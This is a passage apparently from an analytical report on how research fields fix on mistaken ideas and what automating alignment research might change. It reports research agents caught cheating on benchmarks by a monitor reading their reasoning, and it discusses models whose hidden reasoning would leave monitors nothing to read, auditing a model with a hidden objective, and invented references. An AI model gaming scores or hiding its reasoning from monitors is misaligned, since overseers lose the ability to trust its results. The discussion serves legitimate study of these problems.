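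In 2019, Richard Border, Matthew Keller and colleagues published their analysis plan, then tested 18 of the most-studied candidate genes for depression in samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people. As a group, the 18 genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes. Keller said that depression is still heritable, but through a great many variants with tiny effects (University of Colorado Boulder, *Do depression genes exist?*, 2019).

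Most of the earlier studies had been far too small to detect such effects. In the 2000s, the median study of how a candidate gene interacts with the environment had 345 participants. Reliably detecting the strongest single variant in a later genome-wide study would take about 34,100 participants, roughly a hundred times as many. In that decade, 96 percent of new findings were statistically significant, compared with 27 percent of attempts to repeat them.

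Sixteen years passed between Caspi's paper and Border's test. The original choice of genes was reasonable given what researchers knew at the time, which makes it a second-degree misfortune in Liebowitz and Margolis's classification. Continuing with small studies after the large negative results looks more like a third-degree error, because researchers already had good reason to demand bigger samples.

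### The amyloid hypothesis

The amyloid hypothesis of Alzheimer's disease has also survived many failures, but nobody has clearly refuted it. It holds that the disease begins when a protein, amyloid-beta, builds up in the brain. John Hardy and Gerald Higgins gave its best-known statement in 1992. Genetics strongly supports it, since rare mutations that affect how the body makes amyloid can cause the disease in middle age.

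For years, trials of drugs against amyloid had poor results. In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration approved one antibody, aducanumab, because it cleared amyloid from the brain, although the evidence that it helped patients was disputed. Its maker discontinued it in 2024. A second antibody, lecanemab, had a clearer result in 2022: it slowed decline by 27 percent over 18 months, a difference of 0.45 points on an 18-point scale of memory and everyday functioning.

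The Cochrane review *Are medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins*, published in April 2026, pooled 17 trials with 20,342 participants. It judged the drugs' effects on thinking and dementia severity at 18 months to be trivial, and recommended that future research focus on other mechanisms. Brain swelling occurred in 119 of every 1,000 people on the drugs, compared with 12 on placebo.

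Many Alzheimer's researchers rejected the conclusion. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that 15 of the 17 trials tested drugs that had failed or that their makers had withdrawn. Averaging those results with the results for two successful drugs could hide a real benefit. Maria Carrillo of the Alzheimer's Association told HealthDay, in *New Alzheimer's drugs provide no meaningful benefit, major evidence review concludes*, that regulators had approved drugs of this type on rigorous evidence and that patients in ordinary clinics were getting similar benefits. But the review describes even the effects of the two leading drugs, lecanemab and donanemab, as trivial, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Amyloid-targeting Alzheimer's drugs 'probably' not effective* (2026). Much of the remaining disagreement is therefore about how large a benefit must be to matter to patients, which another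 trial of the same kind would not settle.

Supporters can also argue that patients received the drugs too late in the disease. Redacción Médica's *El alzhéimer cambia de paradigma y prepara el terreno para su tratamiento* (2026) describes a trial, TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3, that is testing whether treating people before they have symptoms delays the onset of symptoms. Lakatos would presumably approve of this adjustment, because it leads to a new prediction that could fail.

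A rival approach targets another protein, tau. In a mid-stage trial, people on one dose of the drug diranersen declined 38 percent less over 96 weeks than those who had started on placebo, a difference of 1.09 points on the same 18-point scale (Volpe, 2026, *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline*). Higher doses did no better, and nobody yet knows why (Bell, 2026, *Biogen data highlight promise, questions surrounding tau-targeting Alzheimer's drugs*). Success against tau would not refute the amyloid hypothesis either, because amyloid could trigger the damage that tau does.

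Alzheimer's drugs became very good at removing amyloid, which researchers can confirm on a scan, but they have not helped patients as much. This is the closest parallel with automated alignment research, where agents that optimize for an alignment benchmark could raise the score without improving alignment as much.

### Sparse autoencoders

Alignment has a shorter example of its own in the work on sparse autoencoders. A single unit inside a language model often responds to many unrelated things, which makes the model's internal activity hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that describes this activity using a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to recognizable concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

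The use of sparse autoencoders spread quickly. In October 2023, Anthropic published results on a tiny one-layer model. By May 2024 it had extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, and in June OpenAI extracted 16 million from GPT-4. That summer, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for other researchers to use.

In March 2025, Lewis Smith, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that they were giving fundamental research on sparse autoencoders lower priority. They had tested whether the method helped detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the training data. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's internal activity, did better and took less compute. Training sparse autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team kept the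 method as one of its tools but suspected that the field had over-invested in it. On AxBench, a benchmark released two months earlier, simpler methods had also done better at detecting concepts and steering models.

Defenders reply that these tests measured the wrong thing. Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues argued in June 2025 that sparse autoencoders are poor at acting on concepts people already know but useful for discovering ones they don't. Somebody has to think of harmful intent before they can build a probe for it. The Google DeepMind team had itself found the features fairly helpful for spotting faults in datasets. In March 2025, Anthropic had four teams investigate a model with a hidden objective. Three teams found it using tools that included sparse autoencoders, but they also had the training data, so the exercise doesn't show how much the autoencoders helped.

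Work on sparse autoencoders has continued. In December 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, which provides them and related tools for its newer Gemma 3 models. The same month, its interpretability team argued for judging research by measurable progress on concrete tasks.

Google DeepMind's team changed course only 17 months after Anthropic's first paper, even though it had invested heavily in the method. This is encouraging evidence that alignment researchers can reconsider quickly, but the test was easy to run and there was a simple alternative to compare against. It is still unclear whether the decision was right, because that depends partly on whether detecting a known concept is a fair test of a tool for finding unknown ones.

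### Causes of delay that automation could change

Of the causes of delay, automation probably weakens career incentives the most. A scientist who has built a laboratory around an idea loses status by dropping it, a problem agents don't have. But people still decide what the agents study. *What just happened?*, a critical history of alignment research by someone who joined OpenAI in 2021, blames an "extreme fear of publicly criticizing powerful people" for letting bad strategies persist. The author admits once voting down a forum post for fear of alienating OpenAI. The history is one participant's interpretation. Still, agents would do little to remove that kind of fear, and a company could also train its own agents to avoid such criticism.

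Automation makes some dissent cheaper to fund, because a skeptic could use agents to test a popular method without hiring a team. But it also lets a funder who already believes in that method buy much more work on it, so cheaper research helps correct flawed programmes only if some of the money goes to skeptics.

Automated research could make review a bigger obstacle to new ideas, because human reviewers would be even more overloaded than the readers in Chu and Evans's largest fields. AI reviewers could keep up with the volume, but if every journal and funder used similar models, their shared errors could block an unusual idea everywhere.

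Slow, expensive tests delayed both medical fields. Border's team needed hundreds of thousands of volunteers, and an Alzheimer's trial has to wait for patients to decline. No amount of cheap labor would have replaced the volunteers or the wait. Many alignment experiments, like the sparse autoencoder test, are quick and cheap by comparison, but those that need very large models are not.

Ambiguous results will remain, and agents may make them worse by producing rescue explanations faster than people can check them. For each genetic variant, Border's team ran 32 tests of whether life circumstances changed its effect. If a variant has no effect, each test has a 5 percent chance of a false positive, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is

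1 − 0.95^32 ≈ 0.81

An agent could run thousands of such tests in an afternoon and report only the best results. Border's team guarded against this by setting its analysis plan and a stricter significance threshold beforehand, and supervisors could require agents to do the same.

### Why past fields are an imperfect guide

These few famous cases can't show how long correction usually takes. People remember them because the programs lasted long enough to cause trouble, while ideas that researchers dropped after a year are mostly forgotten and some errors are still undiscovered. Hindsight also makes the candidate-gene researchers look more stubborn than Prout's followers, although both groups kept to an idea that the evidence seemed to contradict.

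Azoulay and colleagues studied the life sciences, where most researchers work in small, fairly separate subfields, and they warn against applying their results to other fields. Fields that need expensive shared equipment may favor insiders more, and fields where people work alone may change more easily. Automated alignment research could have features of both, with many cheap agents and a few companies that control the largest models.

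Medical researchers, however attached they were to a gene or a protein, also had an outside standard because they could eventually check whether people were depressed or losing their memory. In alignment, the equivalent check may be to see how a highly capable system behaves after its developers release it, and waiting for that result could be far more dangerous than waiting for the result of a drug trial.

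No one knows how long the delays seen in human science would last in automated science. Agents might get through the same cycle in months if the 16 years between Caspi's paper and Border's test were mostly due to slow work and researchers protecting their careers. But if the field was mostly waiting for decisive data, agents would spend much of the wait producing more papers on the wrong genes.

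## How errors pass through chains of results and citations

Papers on the wrong genes do the most damage when later work depends on them. Suppose a conclusion rests on ten steps, each right with probability 0.95, and a mistake in any step ruins it. The probability that the conclusion is sound is then

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

An independent check that catches half the errors cuts the error rate from 5 to 2.5 percent per step, which raises the probability that all ten steps are correct to 0.975^10, or about 0.78. A checker that shares the author's assumptions catches fewer errors. If 60 percent of the author's errors come from shared assumptions, and the checker catches half of the others, it catches only 20 percent of all the errors.

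| Who checks each step | Probability that all ten steps are right |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.60 |
| One checker with the author's blind spots | 0.66 |
| Any number of such checkers | At most 0.74 |
| One independent checker | 0.78 |
| Two independent checkers | 0.88 |

With these figures, one independent checker is better than any number of checkers like the author. This is a problem for AI agents that check each other's work, since their errors are probably correlated.

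Most research is less fragile than a ten-step chain, because several lines of evidence may support the same step, and later experiments often fail visibly when an earlier result is wrong. But the plan for automated researchers that Bowkis and colleagues examine is a chain, in which each generation of agents provides evidence that the next is safe. If each assessment independently had a 95 percent chance of being right, there would be a 77 percent chance that the first five were all right.

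### A fact made by citation

Researchers also pass errors on when they cite each other. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) traced how a weakly supported medical claim came to be widely accepted. The claim was that amyloid-beta, the protein in the Alzheimer's dispute, also builds up in muscle fibers and damages them in the disease inclusion body myositis. Greenberg found 242 papers that addressed the claim and mapped the 675 citations attached to their statements about it.

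Four influential papers, all from one laboratory, reported data supporting the claim. Six others, including two from the same laboratory, reported data that weakened or contradicted it. In three of those six, independent teams examined 35 patients. They found no affected fibers in 28 of them and five or fewer in the rest, although a typical sample contains thousands of fibers. The four supportive papers received 94 percent of the citations to these ten, a pattern Greenberg calls citation bias.

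A second distortion, amplification, happens when authors support a claim by citing papers that contain no data on it. Four review articles by one research group lay on 95 percent of the paths through the network, which are chains of papers that each cite the next. Greenberg calls the third distortion invention. For example, three papers cited a study of five patients as confirming the claim, although the study found none of the protein in three patients and only a few affected fibers in the other two. Other authors cited a hypothesis as established fact.

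The network contained 220,553 supportive paths and only 28 critical ones. Counting paths exaggerates the imbalance, because a new paper that cites a popular review adds a path for every chain that already runs through the review. Counting citations is a better measure, and the result was still lopsided, with 636 supportive and 21 critical. When Greenberg simulated a literature in which supportive statements also acknowledged the contrary evidence, five of the six neglected papers became central to the network.

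Greenberg did not test whether the claim was true, and one claim cannot show how common the pattern is. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a similar pattern in the literature on a type of lung surgery, where believers mostly cited each other and seldom cited a skeptical paper. An agent that read only the most-cited papers would probably have accepted the muscle claim too. But an agent could read all 242 papers quickly and trace each statement to its data, which few human authors have time to do.

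### Corrections that readers miss

Other teams can find an error by repeating a study. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), about half of 164 papers held up when researchers repeated the studies, although a failed repeat does not prove the original finding false.

Failing to replicate may do little to reduce a paper's influence. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy compared 80 papers from leading psychology, economics and general science journals in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2021). Papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated, or about 16 more a year. The gap persisted after the failures became public, and only 12 percent of the later citations they checked acknowledged the failure. Experts betting on the outcomes had predicted fairly well which findings would fail, so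 some warning signs were visible beforehand.

The blog post *nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2024), which has the same title as the paper it discusses, points out that the paper's press release turned 153 more citations into "153 times more". The post also objects to calling a paper nonreplicable because a single replication attempt missed a statistical threshold. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy acknowledge that the citation gap is small and not significant in psychology alone.

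A larger study, *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023), found some correction. It followed 228 papers and compared each one's citations with the number its earlier trend predicted. A failed replication was associated with a 14 percent drop, from about 24 citations a year to 21, and the drop grew over time. This is better evidence about how readers respond because it doesn't compare papers that may have differed from the start, but other events could have contributed to the decline. In economics, *Is Economics Self-Correcting?* (Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer) found that critical comments in a leading journal had no effect on citations of the original papers, even when the comments identified substantial problems.

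The way a result is corrected affects how much readers still believe it. *Editorial Decisions May Perpetuate Belief in Invalid Research Findings* (Eriksson and Simpson, 2013) reports three experiments in which belief in a refuted result fell sharply when the refutation appeared in the same journal as the original, and when the original authors conceded. Retraction, in which a journal withdraws a paper, is a stronger signal. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy note that it significantly reduces citations, but it does not end them. A researcher quoted in The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles* observed that scientists constantly cite retracted work.

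### Language models as readers

Language models can miss corrections too. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three open models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, without web access, about 161 prominent retracted papers. Journals had retracted every paper at least nine months before the models' training data ended, but the models described 82 to 88 percent of them as not retracted.

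The three models came from different companies, but they also missed many of the same papers. The best one recognized 29 retractions, and together they recognized only 36. If their errors had been independent, the total would have been about 63. Some retractions are better known than others, which explains part of the overlap, but using all three models was still not much better than using one.

In an earlier study by Thelwall and colleagues, ChatGPT evaluated 217 papers that journals had retracted or someone had seriously questioned. It evaluated each paper 30 times, and none of its 6,510 reports mentioned the retractions or concerns, according to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*. But the prompt did not ask about retractions, so ChatGPT might have had information about one without reporting it.

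When Thelwall gave the models the full text of sound papers, they wrongly reported a retraction in only 0.11 percent of usable answers. Web access helps with detecting retractions. Tay's *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)* describes testing eight literature tools on a well-known retracted paper, and several of them flagged the retraction. Agents like those of Chen and colleagues, which search the web before each experiment, could check every paper they rely on if someone tells them to.

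Finding an error that nobody has reported is harder. Thelwall asked the same three models whether articles in eight journals contained clear errors of method. They flagged 58 to 100 percent of the articles, depending on the model and the journal. An informal check of 30 articles turned up only two allegations that might have been serious, and Thelwall could not be sure of either. A reviewer that objects to almost everything doesn't help researchers tell good papers from bad ones. However, these models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, and the AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study raised many of the same objections as the human graders.

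### References to papers that don't exist

AI systems also add errors to the literature, including invented references. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked up 111 million references from 2.5 million papers to measure how common these are. Some references had always been impossible to match because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, so the researchers counted only the increase since chatbots became common. By August 2025 this increase was 0.39 percent of references on the preprint site arXiv and 0.27 percent in a sample of peer-reviewed biomedical papers. They estimate that the four collections they studied gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

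Existing checks caught few nonexistent references. Moderators let through an estimated 79 percent of those submitted to arXiv. When biology preprints were later published in journals, 85 percent of their unmatched references remained. Other studies suggest that the problem was growing quickly. In biomedicine, the share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026, according to a Lancet study summarized in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026). *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports nearly 300 affected papers at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference.

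People also cite real papers incorrectly. *MyCites* describes a study of 306 citations in ecology, in which 7.2 percent of the cited papers did not support the claim at all. That is about 18 times the rate of invented references on arXiv, although the fields differ. Invented references are the easiest citation error to catch, because a program can look them up. This check may become less reliable, since Google Scholar now lists some nonexistent works that other papers have cited.

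Zhao and colleagues' most relevant finding for research agendas is that, in papers with invented references, the real ones also favored productive and highly cited authors, compared with the references in similar papers. The evidence is only suggestive, but if AI systems recommend prominent work more often than people would, they strengthen the early leads that the urn models describe.

### One measure behind many results

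A flawed benchmark can spread an error to many results that never cite each other. SWE-bench Verified tests coding ability with 500 real problems from software projects, and a model solves a problem if its code passes a set of tests. OpenAI released it in 2024 after software developers had screened the problems for faults. Companies and researchers then used it widely to compare models.

In February 2026, OpenAI said that the benchmark no longer measured progress among the best models. It had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59 percent of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. The training data of leading models also included some of the problems and their solutions.

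Flawed tests and memorized solutions compound each other. A test might require a function name that the problem description never mentions. A model that writes its own correct solution would then fail, while one that remembers the original solution would pass. As scores approached the top, further gains could reflect memory more than skill. The audit implies that at least 82 of the 500 problems, or about 16%, were faulty, while leading models often differed by only a few percentage points.

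Suppose each benchmark has a 5 percent chance of being misleading. If 100 papers each use a different benchmark, about five papers will be wrong, and their disagreement with the rest may reveal the errors. If all 100 use the same benchmark, there is a 5 percent chance that every paper is wrong, in which case repeating the experiments on that benchmark will seem to confirm the wrong results.

Sharing a benchmark also makes correction more efficient, because a single audit can cast doubt on all the affected results. Agents could then rerun the experiments with little effort if the original researchers had kept good records, but many have not. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83 percent had released their code, but only 38 percent had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce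 a run.

### When errors outrun checks

More research spreads errors faster than it finds them if researchers use faulty results faster than they catch them. The average number of new results that inherit an error before someone catches it is roughly

R = average time until someone catches the error / average time between new uses of it

As in an epidemic, the spread of errors depends on R, here the average number of new studies a faulty result enters before someone catches it. Errors multiply when R is above 1 and die out when it is below 1. If a faulty result enters a new study every five months and someone catches it after four months, R is 0.8. If agents triple the speed of both use and checking, R stays at 0.8 and errors die out three times as fast. But if they triple the speed of use and make checking only 50 percent faster, R rises to 1.6 and errors multiply.

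This simple model assumes that someone has to catch each inherited error separately. If researchers record which results depend on which, catching the original error lets them find all the errors inherited from it, and even a fast-spreading mistake becomes manageable.

When a problem's outcomes can be graded and the score is sound, using a bad result soon exposes it, so a greater volume of research speeds up both use and checking. Proof checkers offer similar protection in mathematics. They don't share the author's blind spots, and they have exposed errors in published proofs.

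An agent that builds on a mistaken argument about what a benchmark measures gets no such warning. It can write a hundred papers based on that argument, each making it look better supported. Checking depends on human reviewers, who cannot work much faster, or on AI reviewers, which may miss the same things the agent missed. On such problems, more agents will probably raise R unless the checks use different evidence or reviewers who miss different things.

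## Hardware, software and benchmarks that decide which ideas are tried

An idea can fail before anyone publishes it if testing it requires hardware or software that nobody has. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) named this problem. An idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals. The same thing could happen in alignment, because automated researchers inherit chips, code libraries and benchmarks along with the literature.

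### Neural networks and graphics processors

Hooker's main example is the deep neural network, the kind of system behind today's language models. Researchers had worked out most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, including backpropagation, the standard training method, but deep networks were not widely accepted until decades later.

Training a neural network is mostly matrix multiplication. Ordinary processors (CPUs) are flexible but bad at this, because they handle instructions roughly one at a time and often wait for data from memory. Graphics processors (GPUs), which companies developed for video games and film, perform many simple calculations at once. Researchers began training neural networks on them in the 2000s. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that could recognize cats. A year later, researchers reported doing the same task with two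 CPU cores and four GPUs.

Software had a similar effect. Until the mid-1990s, AI students usually had to learn LISP or Prolog, languages that suited the logical rules most AI researchers then worked with. Neural networks were awkward to write in either, so the people who studied them mostly used lower-level languages such as C++.

Hooker's case is persuasive because hardware changed much more than the algorithms did. But large collections of labeled images also became available around 2010, so researchers had previously lacked data as well as hardware.

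### Why a good fit is partly a merit

Methods that suit the hardware have an advantage because researchers can afford only a limited number of chips and learn more from methods that use them well. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) points out that concentrating on ideas that already run well can speed up progress, as it did for deep learning on GPUs.

A design's advantage over another can depend on the chip it runs on. Suppose design A needs 100 units of arithmetic and keeps a chip 50 percent busy, while design B needs only 40 units but keeps the chip 4 percent busy. A takes 100 / 0.5 = 200 units of chip time and B takes 40 / 0.04 = 1,000, so anyone paying for the chips should choose A. On a different chip that B could keep 40 percent busy, B would take 100 units and might well be the better choice. Such large differences in chip use are plausible because, according to *Compression Trinity* (2026),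 the parts of a modern GPU that multiply matrices are more than ten times as fast as its general-purpose parts.

The transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, fits GPUs unusually well, but that does not fully explain its success. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that processes text one step at a time. The paper counted arithmetic operations rather than hours, which removes the effect of hardware fit. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as many operations as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as many to reach a more demanding one. However, the comparison used a modern transformer and an LSTM from before transformers, so it doesn't show how good LSTMs would be if people had spent as many years improving them.

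### How transformers keep their lead

*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the dominance of GPUs mainly to CUDA, NVIDIA's mature software for programming them. Customers stay with GPUs even when a competing chip matches their raw performance, because switching is expensive.

Chip makers also adapt to the leading design, much as typewriter makers adapted to QWERTY typists. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips multiplied matrices much faster than earlier chips, but sped up the exponential function, which transformers also need, much less. *Fast Polynomial Transcendentals for LLMs* (2026) reports that NVIDIA then doubled the speed of the exponential function in the next version. A rival design is unlikely to get the same treatment. In 2020, Hooker estimated that a new chip takes $30 million to $80 million and two to three years to develop, an investment that makes sense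 only if the chip will stay useful for more than three years. Researchers have some influence over which hardware succeeds, and *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) advises them to write algorithms for new kinds of hardware before they are widely available, which helps create a market for them.

Standard transformers use "full attention", which compares each word or part of a word with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. More efficient kinds of attention skip or summarize most of these comparisons. The Chinese company MiniMax used one in an earlier model but returned to full attention in 2025. In *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, Sun, the company's head of pretraining, explained that the software for the alternatives was much less mature, and that many of them left GPUs idle while data moved in and out of memory. But Sun considered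 evaluation the bigger problem. In small-scale tests, the more efficient design had looked just as good, and its weakness in multi-step reasoning became obvious only in a larger model.

MiniMax switched again in June 2026. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that the new method makes the work more regular by selecting whole blocks of text to compare instead of individual words. For texts of a million tokens, the method cut the arithmetic for attention by a factor of 28.4, but the model generated text only 7.6 times faster on H800 GPUs (SemiAnalysis, *MiniMax M3*). vLLM, a program for running language models, supported the design the day it was released. Full attention's lead was evidently not permanent, but the alternative that succeeded was one that engineers had shaped to fit GPUs.

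### Whether AI-written code opens other paths

If AI agents can write fast programs for any chip or design, unfashionable ideas should become easier to try. Much of the work so far is on kernels, programs that each run one operation on a chip. An agent using *AutoKernel* (2026) can run 300 to 400 experiments on GPU kernels overnight.

So far, agents save the most work on the most popular hardware. *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop* (Chun, 2026) cites a test in which GPT-5.2 wrote correct CUDA kernels for 92 percent of tasks, given four tries at each. It succeeded on 14 percent with Ascend C, a language that has little public code and is used for a different kind of chip. An agent with a deadline would have good reason to stay with CUDA, and the code it wrote would add to the examples available to the next agent.

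Chun also shows that agents can overcome much of this disadvantage. In a 12-day competition, Claude and GPT agents had to speed up three kernels for a sparsely documented chip, the FuriosaAI RNGD. They summarized the manual and checked the summary against it, measured the chip with small test programs, and recorded rules about what code its compiler would accept. Their kernels ended up 9.3 times as fast as the official starting versions and placed 7th of 79 teams. But the starting versions were slow. The kernels were also for Gemma, an ordinary transformer, so the competition didn't test whether agents can help with an unusual kind of model.

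An agent may also need more attempts to work with an unfamiliar design. In *Do AI Agents Understand Computer Architecture?* (Sharan, Chirkov and Abbasloo, 2026), an agent designed a chip in simulation, once with the parts named and once with the same choices shown as anonymous numbers. With the names, its designs were 12.3 percent better on average and took 70.1 percent fewer simulator runs. An idea nobody has written about is a little like the anonymous version, since the agent has less knowledge to draw on. Adding a critic to the anonymous version recovered most of the difference in quality, so this handicap may be fixable.

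### The standard equipment of alignment research

Interpretability researchers have often studied a few small open models, especially the Pythia family and GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. The free library TransformerLens makes such models easy to load and examine. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) repeated a study done on GPT-2 small and Pythia, adding the newer Llama 3.1 8B. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) cites separate studies of how GPT-2 compares numbers and predicts gendered pronouns.

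An automated researcher could do this kind of study with little compute. It can switch off one part of the model, see whether the prediction changes, and score the result automatically. It could not use GPT-2 small to find out how a model hides a goal during a week of programming, because GPT-2 small can't do the programming. Studying that would require a much larger model, more chips, changes to the library and a new way to score the answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an open problem whether current methods will work on designs other than transformers.

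Other methods depend on models reasoning in readable text. The monitor that caught cheating in Chen and colleagues' experiments could read the research agents' written reasoning. One agent called its repeat runs "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model." Anthropic suggests training agents on monitorability benchmarks, which score how faithfully a model's reasoning and output reveal what it is doing. This would give automated researchers another score to improve. But if a model reasoned entirely in internal numbers, the monitor would have nothing to read, and researchers studying how to supervise the model would have to invent their own measures. Even with readable text, the results may be too reassuring, because Anthropic notes that its agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

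Ready-made safety benchmarks narrow the choice further. Chen and colleagues paired a failure with a model only if the untrained model scored between 0.05 and 0.9 on every benchmark for that failure. Each benchmark also needed at least 25 examples and had to run in about half an hour. These rules are sensible, since agents need room to improve and a score that isn't mostly noise. But a model that does something catastrophic in one conversation in a thousand would score 0.999, too high to qualify, and a benchmark of 200 examples, about the average size, would have only an 18 percent chance of catching the behavior.

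Some research directions have no suitable benchmark. One is debate, a supervision method in which two AI systems argue before a less knowledgeable judge. Africa (2026) writes in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that Google DeepMind's work on debate progressed slowly despite a strong team, partly because it needed benchmarks and datasets to optimize against. An agent choosing between debate and a jailbreak benchmark would get results much sooner from the benchmark, regardless of which mattered more.

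### What half an hour of training selects

A tight research budget, such as Chen and colleagues' half an hour on one chip with a small model, also favors methods that work quickly. Suppose one method reduces deception by 10 points in half an hour and then stops helping, while another reduces it by only 2 points in half an hour but by 30 points in a week. Agents with this budget would keep the first and drop the second.

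Small tests can underestimate or overestimate a design. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with computing power, reaching about 77-fold when Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 2017 computing budgets. A small test would have shown that the transformer was better but greatly underestimated its advantage. MiniMax's small tests, by contrast, missed a serious weakness.

Chen and colleagues found a hint that their setup limited how much methods could improve. For two failures, they took methods from different points on the leaderboard and audited them with Petri, which rates bad behavior from 1 to 10. On prompt injection, the lowest-ranked method scored 7.8, a mid-ranked one 2.5 and the top-ranked one 2.1. On deception, the top-ranked method did no better than the mid-ranked one. The cause could be the small models and short training, or the benchmarks, but four methods per failure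 are too few to tell.

Some failures might appear only when an agent works for days. If each test took 48 hours, the full length of a run, a team of five agents would finish five tests instead of the usual 150 or so. Anthropic expects work on such failures to progress more slowly for this reason, and suggests training models to predict which experiments are worth running. Those predictions would presumably be most accurate for methods that resemble earlier ones, so they could disadvantage unusual ideas.

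### How to tell whether a tool has misdirected a field

A tool's popularity doesn't show that it has misdirected research, because good tools are popular too. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on other hardware. Capsule networks, an alternative design for computer vision, run reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs. They may be a good idea held back by the available hardware, or just a mediocre one.

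An old idea that starts to work once its equipment improves, as neural networks did, would be better evidence. Alignment researchers could run a similar test whenever an interpretability library adds a new model, by repeating earlier studies on it. If the conclusions changed, researchers had probably been misled by relying on the most convenient models, and if the conclusions held, that reliance had done little harm, at least for the questions they had studied.

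The effect of a budget is easier to test. Researchers could take twenty methods from the agents' records, including some that the agents dropped early, and train each for 50 hours instead of half an hour, using 1,000 chip-hours in total. They could then compare the methods on a test the agents had never optimized for. If the dropped methods often beat the winners, the short budget had led the agents to drop better methods.

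### Agents that build their own tools

Software is probably the obstacle that agents could do most to remove. An agent writing an interpretability library for a new model could find its own bugs by checking that the model gives the same output through the library as it does when run normally. Researchers would then have less reason to keep returning to GPT-2 small.

Hardware will be slower to change, because manufacturing a new chip still takes a long time even when agents speed up the design. *ArchAgent* (2026) describes agents that, in simulation, improved on the best human-designed rules for managing a chip's fast memory, and did so three to five times faster than people had designed those rules.

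Benchmarks are the hardest of these tools to replace, because no program can check whether a test of deception measures the kind of deception that matters. Wen and colleagues think designing evaluations is becoming the main bottleneck in alignment research. Africa, writing in March 2026, expected AI to help people think of precise versions of a vague concern, but did not expect it to replace, within 18 months, human judgment about which version was right.

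Agents also need a reason to build something new. Chun's agents studied their chip because they could not write good programs for it otherwise. An agent with a working benchmark and 48 hours to raise its score has no such reason, and building a tool for a different question would only use up its time. Raschka reports in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* that MiniMax's M2.7 model spent 100 rounds modifying its own programming tools and its scores improved by 30 percent, but those scores came from the company's existing evaluations.

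Agents' own tools can also preserve old assumptions. When the chip's software changed during the competition, Chun's agents rechecked their 141 rules about what the compiler and chip would accept. They confirmed 78, rewrote 16 and discarded 2. They kept the other 45 without finding evidence for or against them, so a later agent using the same notes might avoid programs that now work.

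## What AI has done so far in working science

Scientists used AI tools for decades before they had research agents, and the results give some support to both predictions about automated research. In the natural sciences, papers that use AI cover a narrower range of topics than other papers. In mathematics and theoretical computer science, AI systems overturned two long-standing beliefs in the autumn of 2026 and found a flaw in a proof that had been accepted for 40 years.

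### A narrower range of topics

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, studied 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They left out computer science and mathematics, where much of the work develops AI instead of applying it. They trained a language model to tell from a paper's title and abstract whether the research had used AI. The model agreed well with human experts (an F1 score of 0.875, where 1 is perfect) and classified 310,957 papers, or 0.75 percent of the total, as using AI.

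To measure the range of topics, the researchers used a second model to turn each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew random batches of papers and measured the approximate diameter of the region each batch covered. The median diameter was 4.63 percent smaller for papers that used AI. The difference appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70 percent of their subfields.

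Papers that cited the same earlier work also cited one another 22 percent less often if that earlier work had used AI. Hao and colleagues describe the result as "lonely crowds" around popular topics, in which people are more likely to duplicate each other's work without knowing it.

Individual AI papers don't seem to cause the narrowing, since the papers citing a typical AI paper covered slightly more ground than those citing other papers. The best explanation Hao and colleagues found was that scientists use AI most where data are plentiful. A topic's funding priority and earlier impact made almost no difference. Scientists also have a strong personal incentive to use AI. Those who did published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations, and began leading projects 1.37 years earlier.

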